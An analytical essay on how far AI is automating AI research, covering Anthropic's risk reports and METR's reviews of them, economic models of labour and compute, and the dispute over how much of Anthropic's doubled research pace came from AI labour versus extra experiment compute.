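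Anthropic's risk report again rated the risk from automated research "low". According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its models had saturated its best task-based tests. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

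METR had been harsher in its May review of the February report. It said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, because the argument relied on a weak staff survey and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. By August, Anthropic was estimating that speedup directly, so METR could dispute a specific figure.

The disagreement over thresholds continued into November. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was close to its threshold for drastically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR, read Anthropic's policy alongside METR's assessment and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

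### Measures companies could publish

Many of these disputes arise because companies choose their own measures and publish them irregularly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Besides the staff surveys and trials mentioned earlier, several of these would help show which stages of research AI is speeding up.

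| Measure | Who could track it | What it could add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with time-tracking software from outside groups | Whether hours are moving from coding to choosing experiments and reviewing |
| How a company divides its compute | Companies; outsiders, from public sources; governments, in confidence | Whether research agents are taking chips from experiments |
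| Share of research spending that goes to capital | Companies; governments, in confidence | Whether computing power is replacing staff |
| Number of researchers | Companies; outsiders, from public sources | Whether faster progress comes from a larger staff |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies; outside groups, through surveys; governments, in confidence | Whether AI has begun to choose research directions |
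| Retrospective checks of oversight | Companies | How many AI errors got past review |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute and the capital share relatively easy for companies to track. Recording how researchers spend their time takes more effort, and checking past oversight takes the most. But the harder measures are more informative about which stages of research speed up. Higher spending on chips doesn't show whether researchers choose better experiments, while a record of their hours would at least show whether they have more time to choose them.

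The measures are most useful together. If researchers spent less time coding and produced more sound results with no increase in staff or experiment compute, AI would probably be helping with more than coding. If only the volume of code and the hours of review rose, review would be holding back most of the gain. Another warning sign, from Chan and colleagues, is a company using AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

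Companies would be reluctant to publish some of these figures, for the same commercial reasons that led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that companies share others only with auditors. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as the share of work that Claude leads, which so far only Anthropic's own models have rated.

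## Economic models of research labour and compute

Economists use a production function, a formula that calculates output from inputs, to estimate how much faster research would go if AI labour kept growing while the stock of chips stayed the same. For AI research, the main inputs are labour, whether from people or AI, and experiment compute. Company records can't show that speedup, but they do show how much work AI does and how fast models improve.

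### Effort and harder ideas

Most of these models adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how new ideas drive economic growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the version for an AI company as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here A is the quality of the company's algorithms, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and F is research effort, which combines labour and compute. The constant θ sets the scale. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for teams repeating each other's work when they work at the same time. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress.

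The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, constant effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, ideas are getting harder to find, and the percentage shrinks unless effort keeps growing.

Long-run progress depends on the ratio λ/(1 − φ), which economists call the returns to research. It is the number of times algorithm quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If AI does all the research and effort grows in proportion to algorithm quality, progress accelerates when the returns are above 1, because each doubling of quality leads to more than one further doubling, and slows down when they are below 1.

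In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Their central estimates of the returns to this effort were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were very wide. Counting a field's papers also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use a component called the residual connection, which draws heavily on work in computer vision.

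### Combining labour with compute

Economists usually give effort the following form:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

L is labour, K is experiment compute, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The formula assumes that σ is constant, however much of each input the company has.

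When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and effort cannot exceed K × (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)), however much labour the company adds. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of progress has this form, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and AI raises labour to 10 while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort becomes

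1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55 = 1.8,

which is what Amdahl's law gives for a process that spends half its time on labour. The table shows the result at other elasticities and for larger increases in labour.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | about 32,000 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 316 | none |
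| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Whether the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1 or 0.83 makes little difference to predicted research output when labour increases tenfold, but changes it by a factor of 16 when labour increases 100,000-fold. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore matters little for a lab whose staff do several times as much work with AI, but it could determine how much research speeds up if AI labour grows by several orders of magnitude.

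If a lab also had to use a fifth of its experiment compute to run the agents that give it ten times the labour, K would fall to 0.8. At an elasticity of 0.5, effort would then rise to only 1.5 times its original level instead of 1.8 times.

### Estimates from AI companies' spending

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the way four labs divided their resources between compute and staff. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year, and fitted

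ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p),

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Much of the data is rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the price of compute depends on guesses about which chips each company used.

With K as raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. They then tried a second version, because a lab that trains larger models may also need larger test runs. In this version the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford replaces raw compute:

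E = x × (research compute) / (training compute)

The factor x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier model gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. This time the estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

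The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same spending because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending grew, which happens when one input can easily replace another. But training runs grew even faster than compute became cheaper, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something whose price is rising probably can't easily replace it. The conclusion therefore depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments.

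The second estimate also depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates would not change. But a constant ratio means that every lab could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the input being studied does not vary in the data. Once the regression controls for training compute, only headcount still varies, and the −0.10 mostly reflects how staff numbers moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

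The ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that final training took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute, which suggests that much of the compute counted as training in the press report may have gone to experiments.

The estimate for raw compute isn't stable either. It fell to 1.49 on data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means the inputs are complements. The margin of error for 0.89 does include 1, however. The near-frontier estimate stayed around zero or below in every check, but its margin of error extends to about 0.7 when it allows for mistakes in the data. The study therefore does more to show what the disagreement is about than to settle it.

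### How strongly compute limits progress

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, people mostly argued from data on other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) cites an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research had a similar elasticity, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

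Epoch AI adds that, among the software fields it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. It also notes that researchers have been automating their programming for decades, first with software libraries and recently with AI, without a dramatic acceleration in science. Epoch AI considers all of this low-quality evidence and accepts that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled, which weakens the point about automation, though AI may not explain all of that increase.

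Tom Davidson answered this case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of the elasticity for other industries run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which with equal weights implies ceilings between 2 and 100 times the current pace. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop them early and optimise every piece of code. He therefore thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgement about what such researchers could achieve, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

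His argument is stronger when he explains why estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an AI-driven acceleration could change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI labour can become smarter and faster as well as more plentiful. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, because producers find new methods that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, though testing a new way of doing research could itself require experiments.

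Another weakness of the formula is that it limits both inputs in the same way. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a lab with a fixed staff could never more than double its effort by buying chips. A low elasticity also implies that labs would spend a smaller share of their budgets on compute as it became cheaper, but they spent a larger share. It is therefore hard to believe if the input is raw compute, but more plausible if the input is near-frontier experiments, because labs have had to buy far more compute just to run the same number of them.

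Davidson also argues that compute doesn't really stay fixed, because if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then grow and the ceiling rises. A sceptic can reply that the same algorithms also improve the frontier model, so experiments need more capable models too, and the number of near-frontier experiments the chips can run stays the same.

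He answers that researchers may be able to learn enough from ever smaller runs. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though near-frontier experiments became scarcer because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which hiring more researchers could not have made up for fewer experiments. It is weaker evidence against 0.7, because labs did hire many more researchers. Bigger training runs may also explain part of the steady progress. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that work better at larger scale. In that case, part of the gain would stop once compute stopped growing.

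Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance of a very large acceleration despite the limits on compute. He defined this as better software improving training within a year, on the same hardware, as much as a 100,000-fold increase in compute would.

Even if the elasticity is exactly 1, so that there is no ceiling, the result depends heavily on γ, the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, and in a competitive market γ should equal that share. Ten times the labour then raises effort by 10^(1/3), or 2.2 times, instead of the 3.2 times that equal weights would give. The returns that matter for acceleration also fall to a third of their original value, because only the labour part of effort grows. Ho and Whitfill find that this puts all their estimates below 1. Their highest, about 1.9 for language models, becomes 0.6. With the exponent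 of 0.55 on labour from Greenblatt's formula, it would become 1.04, just enough for progress to accelerate. The disagreement over whether software alone could drive an acceleration can therefore depend on a budget share that no lab has published in detail.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. The group includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They think the answer depends on whether useful experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, and that more data from companies could settle it. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each improves the software, though only a large lab could do this at full scale.

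### The feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the source of growth in research labour, which has so far been left unexplained. Better algorithms produce more capable AI models, the models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. The paper uses A for algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

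They ask when this loop would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. Automating all research wouldn't guarantee it, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI labour grows. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(returns to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

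Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate how much algorithmic efficiency raises capability, they use the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, assuming that better algorithms help as much as an equivalent increase in compute. They estimate that each unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds about 6.5 points, so a tripling adds about 7.

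The acceleration therefore sustains itself if each ECI point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make a lab's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They combine this gap with the median answer of 4 in Anthropic's staff poll, which gives

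ln(4) / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. This is well short of 15%, and they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

The estimated gain of 9% per ECI point could easily be too high. Anthropic thinks the figure of 4 is an overestimate, and it came from a poll about a different model, Mythos Preview. That figure also measures labour, while the condition is about total research effort, which includes experiment compute. With Greenblatt's exponent, the gain would be only about 5% per ECI point.

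However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first 10 points raised productivity by half and the last 6 brought the total gain to a factor of 4. The gain per point would be 4% over the first 10 points and 16% over the last 6, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a newer estimate, covering every stage of training, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But inputs may also have been growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calibration is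 most useful for showing which numbers labs would need to publish.

### Narrow abilities and growth spurts

The loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which determine how useful AI is in the rest of the economy. Models could become extremely good at well-defined optimisation while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without AI improving as quickly at the tasks most people use it for.

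Something similar can happen within research. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, training can then at most double in efficiency, however much that part improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some parts also have a low natural limit. Code that already runs at half the speed its chip allows can at most double in speed.

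They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making inference cheaper, and smaller ones in designing new model architectures. The evidence on coding and research taste supports this. If they are right, rapid improvement in training code one year is weak evidence about progress the next year, unless AI has also begun to help with the harder parts of research.

METR paid for AI agents to speed up NanoGPT training and compared their results with those of human researchers. It estimated from interviews that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, long before returns to spending on people did. Cunningham and colleagues take this as evidence that spending more on inference compute alone soon stops producing better algorithms. The agents'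 curve comes from a single run, and the results date from July 2026, so newer models may get further.

Revenue can also strengthen the loop. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, so in practice compute doesn't stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues leave this effect out of the calibration because it works more slowly than software improvements. It can still matter within a year for a single fast-growing lab, and it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether better reasoning or more hardware produced the progress.

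### Four stages in one quantity

All these models combine ideation, coding, the work of running experiments and analysis into one number, L, which causes errors because AI doesn't improve them all equally. In the invented 100-hour research cycle used earlier, people worked for 60 hours, 35 of them on coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster and every project needs the same mix of work, those 60 hours fall to 28.5, so labour rises 2.1 times. At an elasticity of 0.83, research effort then rises about 1.4 times, whereas entering a tenfold rise in labour would give 2.8.

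A single quantity also doesn't show which part of research better judgement improves. Suppose AI chooses experiments so well that researchers learn as much from each run as they did from two before. This in effect doubles the lab's compute, so K should rise from 1 to 2. With ten times the labour and an elasticity of 0.5, effort would be 3.3 instead of 1.8, and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4. The scarcer compute is, the more a lab gains from better choices compared with faster coding. The TasteVal results suggest that the gain from better choices may be large, at least on small problems with quick feedback.

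Errors in analysis have the opposite effect, because the lab has to repeat runs, which in effect lowers K. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better ideation and analysis could also raise x, the amount researchers learn from small runs. Whitfill and Wu treat x as constant, which in effect assumes that AI is no better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives another reason not to treat research labour as a single quantity. Doing so implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and tracks both the share that AI can do at all and how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. A self-sustaining acceleration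 requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only the share grows, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

In Tadepalli's central estimate, the returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1. Both did in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. More clearly, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, so a shortage of AI labour may limit progress more than the tasks AI can't do.

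That ranking depends on a questionable assumption about how fast the share grows. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its METR time horizon and no longer ones, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. But some short tasks are still hard for AI. A researcher might choose between two projects in an afternoon, yet most models with much longer horizons still predict such choices poorly. If tasks like these are essential and AI learns them slowly, the share will grow more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

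Tadepalli makes clear that the model also leaves out experiment compute. It can show when AI labour could replace human labour, but not whether a lab would then have enough compute to test the ideas. No published model yet represents the stages of research separately and includes both experiment compute and the chips that agents use.

Anthropic has some of the necessary data. According to Tadepalli, the company has sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has published only the totals. With the ratings for each category, economists could replace the single labour term L with a separate quantity for each stage.

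## How much of the acceleration came from AI labour

If progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, as METR estimates, and AI labour is the main reason, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, because labour is only one input to progress. In November 2026 Cotra used this reasoning to estimate that staff do about 10 times as much research work with AI as they would without it, a ratio called the labour multiplier. The estimate depends heavily on assumptions that outsiders can't yet check, including how much compute Anthropic gave to experiments.

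### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Models improve because better algorithms get more out of each unit of training compute, and because labs use more training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so better algorithms must account for all of it. Suppose that algorithms supplied a share s of progress at the old pace, and that training compute still contributes the rest at its old rate. If algorithms now improve m times as fast, overall progress is s × m + (1 − s) times as fast as before. For this to equal 2, m has to be

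m = 1 + 1/s.

Algorithms must now improve 3 times as fast as before if they supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3 times. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share at perhaps 60% or 80%, which would require them to improve 2.7 or 2.25 times as fast.

Cotra then estimates how much more labour the faster algorithmic progress would require. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times, a slightly wider range than before, to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it. Squaring this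 range gives 4 to 9 times the labour.

Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. As ideas got harder to find, labs used to keep a steady pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. A faster pace needs faster growth in labour, but the human workforce is growing at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold progress at double the old pace.

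This last step is the least certain. Suppose, for example, that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both used to triple every year, and that efficiency now improves 2.5 times as fast. Efficiency is then 1.5 times as high after three months as it would have been at the old rate, and 5.2 times as high after a year. If each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard, effort must be multiplied by those factors as well as by the original 2.5. With Cotra's equal weights, the labour multiplier is about 6 at the start, 14 after three months and 170 after a year.

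Nobody at Anthropic seems to have reported a figure near 170. If progress has been twice as fast for a whole year, either the difficulty of finding new ideas is rising more slowly than in this example, or something besides labour has helped. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain, and the similar figure of 12 that staff reported informally supports it only weakly. According to Brinsa, staff answered with emoji votes in Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

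### Greenblatt's weights

Ryan Greenblatt's formula for algorithmic progress, set out in a Redwood Research post, gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute an exponent of 0.45. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms, so algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall progress. With experiment compute unchanged, that takes 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3, times as much labour. Doubling algorithmic progress alone would take 3.5 times as much.

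The exponents are guesses, meant for increases of less than about 30 times. Greenblatt also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. The table gives the labour multiplier that would double overall progress under different exponents if experiment compute stayed on its old trend.

| Weight on labour | Algorithms supplied 80% of earlier progress | Two-thirds | Half |
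| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 4.4 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 21 | 39 |

The weight on labour matters more than the share of progress from algorithms. A multiplier of 4 is believable for staff who use coding agents all day, but 39 is hard to believe. So if the weight is as low as 0.3, AI labour alone probably can't explain the doubling.

Anthropic and outside researchers have also disagreed about this calculation. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of overall progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it was seeing. If it was seeing the fourfold gain from its staff poll, the required multiplier would be about 40. Under Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier that large would make overall progress more than five times as fast. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate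 and put the multiplier at that time at about 1.55, which would have made overall progress roughly a fifth faster. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, overall progress would double in speed at a multiplier of about 8.

### Tadepalli's objection

Cotra's calculation keeps experiment compute on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company wouldn't have kept it there. If AI lets researchers propose and write three times as many experiments, each additional chip becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. The company should buy chips, or move them from other uses, until experiments are no longer so short of compute.

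Under Greenblatt's formula, if the price of compute doesn't change, tripling labour makes it optimal to triple experiment compute too. Algorithmic progress then triples, with labour contributing a factor of 3^0.55, or 1.83, and compute a factor of 3^0.45, or 1.64. Because these factors multiply, it is natural to split the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which gives labour 55% and compute 45%.

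METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli puts AI labour's share below half by attributing part of that 80% to extra experiment compute. If compute accounts for 45% of it, AI labour caused 44% of the acceleration, extra compute 36%, and other causes the remaining 20%.

The next table works through less extreme cases. It is illustrative because Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed for a measurement. In every row, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before, which doubles the rate of overall progress if algorithms previously supplied two-thirds of it.

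| Experiment compute, relative to its old trend | Labour multiplier needed | Labour's share of the gain, in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 66% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 55% |

If Anthropic doubled its experiment compute relative to the old trend, its staff would need to do only 3 times as much work, instead of 5.3 times, to produce the same doubling in the pace of progress. Labour would account for about two-thirds of the gain. The median of 4 from the March 2026 staff poll would then be more than enough to explain the acceleration, and Cotra's figure of 10 would be much too high.

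### Did experiment compute really grow faster?

The objection only works if experiment compute rose above its old trend. Total compute spending has grown very fast, but it was already doing so for years. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures can't show whether experiment compute rose above trend after October 2025, because they include the cost of serving customers and the fourfold yearly growth describes the whole period.

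If experiment compute had been growing fourfold a year, like total compute, it would have had to grow eightfold in one year to reach twice the level its old trend predicted, or tenfold to reach 2.5 times that level. If total compute kept growing fourfold, the share going to experiments would have had to rise by the same factor of 2 or 2.5, for example from 20% to 40% or 50%. A lab could do that, but only by taking many chips from customers or from final training.

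Tadepalli considers a related weakness, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model. Extra compute probably gets more expensive as the lab uses more of it, so the best response to more labour would be a smaller increase in compute. But for labour to account for 80% of the acceleration, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling of compute, or Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli thinks such slow adjustment is unlikely, because labs constantly monitor how they divide their chips.

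Staff comments to METR fit Tadepalli's account but don't prove it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Those extra experiments need chips. Barlark quotes another researcher who no longer felt limited by code, only by ideas and compute. However, researchers could run more experiments on the same chips by making each one smaller or by leaving fewer chips idle, and that gain would come from labour.

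Different weights could also lower AI labour's share. If labour's weight were one-third, as Ho and Whitfill's guess about research spending would suggest, AI labour would account for only about 27% of the acceleration by the same calculation, instead of 44%.

### Two meanings of "due to AI"

METR and Tadepalli may disagree less than their percentages suggest. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI made experiments easier to write, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. In that sense AI caused the whole gain, and METR could reasonably count it that way. Barlark reports that Tadepalli offers this as a charitable reading of the 80%.

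The smaller share comes from asking instead how much faster research would go with AI but without the extra chips. In the worked example with doubled experiment compute, tripling labour alone would make algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress would then be about 1.55 times as fast, instead of twice as fast. The smaller share is more useful for estimating what better reasoning does for a lab with a fixed stock of chips. It also matters for regulation. Tadepalli argues that his result favours limiting research compute, because doing so would remove part of the acceleration even if AI kept making researchers more productive.

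### What the doubling says about compute bottlenecks

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI labour roughly doubled progress over the past year without being held back by a shortage of compute. He thinks this rules out strong versions of the view, held by some economists, that if labour grows faster and compute doesn't, the shortage of compute will cancel most of the benefit. He still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the more plausible version of the view.

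Suppose that labour and compute have equal weights and that algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast while compute stayed on its old trend. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute must then be above about 0.57, because below that no amount of labour could have produced the gain. At an elasticity of 0.6, the gain would have required 40 times the labour, which is hard to believe. At 0.7, it would have required about 11 times, close to Cotra's estimate, and more labour alone could not raise algorithmic progress above 5 times its old pace. Anthropic could therefore have doubled its progress without noticing a bottleneck and still be unable to double it again through labour alone.

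Davidson's argument depends on his claim that compute growth has not accelerated. METR established this for training compute, but Tadepalli's objection is about experiment compute. If experiment compute was twice its old trend, even an elasticity of 0.5 would fit the evidence, and the labour multiplier would only need to be 3.3. The doubling would then be much weaker evidence against a strong bottleneck, because Anthropic would have eased it by adding chips.

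METR also saw no strongly diminishing returns, according to Mowshowitz. This and the lack of an obvious bottleneck both fit either account if Anthropic keeps buying chips.

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, the second somewhat stronger and the third slightly stronger. He revised the third partly because progress became easier for a time, for example when reinforcement learning gave labs a new way to improve their models. AI labour didn't produce this progress, even if the two came at the same time. If AI labour explains less of the acceleration, more of it must have come from research effort being more productive than people thought.

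He thinks the overall case for a self-sustaining acceleration is stronger than before but far from overwhelming. Even without such an acceleration, he expects fully automating AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

### Other causes and possible errors

Researchers had already proposed rival explanations before METR's assessment. In a discussion of the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists four:

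- chance, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index
- an unusually large increase in training compute, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use
- models learning general skills as agents, which would speed up progress on tests of agents
- much more productive researchers

METR's later evidence counts against the second explanation, and the scores of newer unreleased models make a single lucky jump less likely. The third explanation is harder to rule out, because better agents would both raise benchmark scores and do more research work.

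Hiring may also have contributed to the speedup. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher named it as probably the biggest factor, and that staff had no consensus on how much came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. METR's team wasn't unanimous about the doubling.

Bot Mutiny recounts METR's reasons why its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The true acceleration could be higher if research is closer to automation than it seems, or lower if non-AI factors matter more or Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. The interval around the benchmark trend also understates the total uncertainty, since it covers only errors in each model's score. METR's answer depends on how it assumes task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions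 fit the data about equally well.

The calculation magnifies these errors. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration of 1.3 or 3. With Greenblatt's weights and compute on its old trend, an acceleration of 1.3 would require a labour multiplier of about 2, and an acceleration of 3 would require about 12. If progress did double but AI caused only 80% of the increase, AI would need to multiply labour by about 4.2 instead of 5.3. The public evidence is therefore compatible with both modest help from coding agents and something close to Cotra's picture.

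### Figures that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is experiment compute for each quarter since early 2024. If that compute stayed on its old trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's objection fails and Davidson's reading gains a lot of support. Anthropic's September 2026 snapshot of compute allocation can't show a change in trend, so the company would have to publish earlier quarters as well. It would also have to separate the compute used for experiments from the compute that runs its research agents, because these models count agents as labour.

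Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment. Those estimates would replace the first step of Cotra's calculation with a measurement. If algorithms have improved only 1.5 times as fast since October 2025 as before, then either the index exaggerates the acceleration or something other than algorithms and training compute contributed to it. Estimating algorithmic progress takes care, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. For this reason, Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) asks companies to publish data on algorithmic progress.

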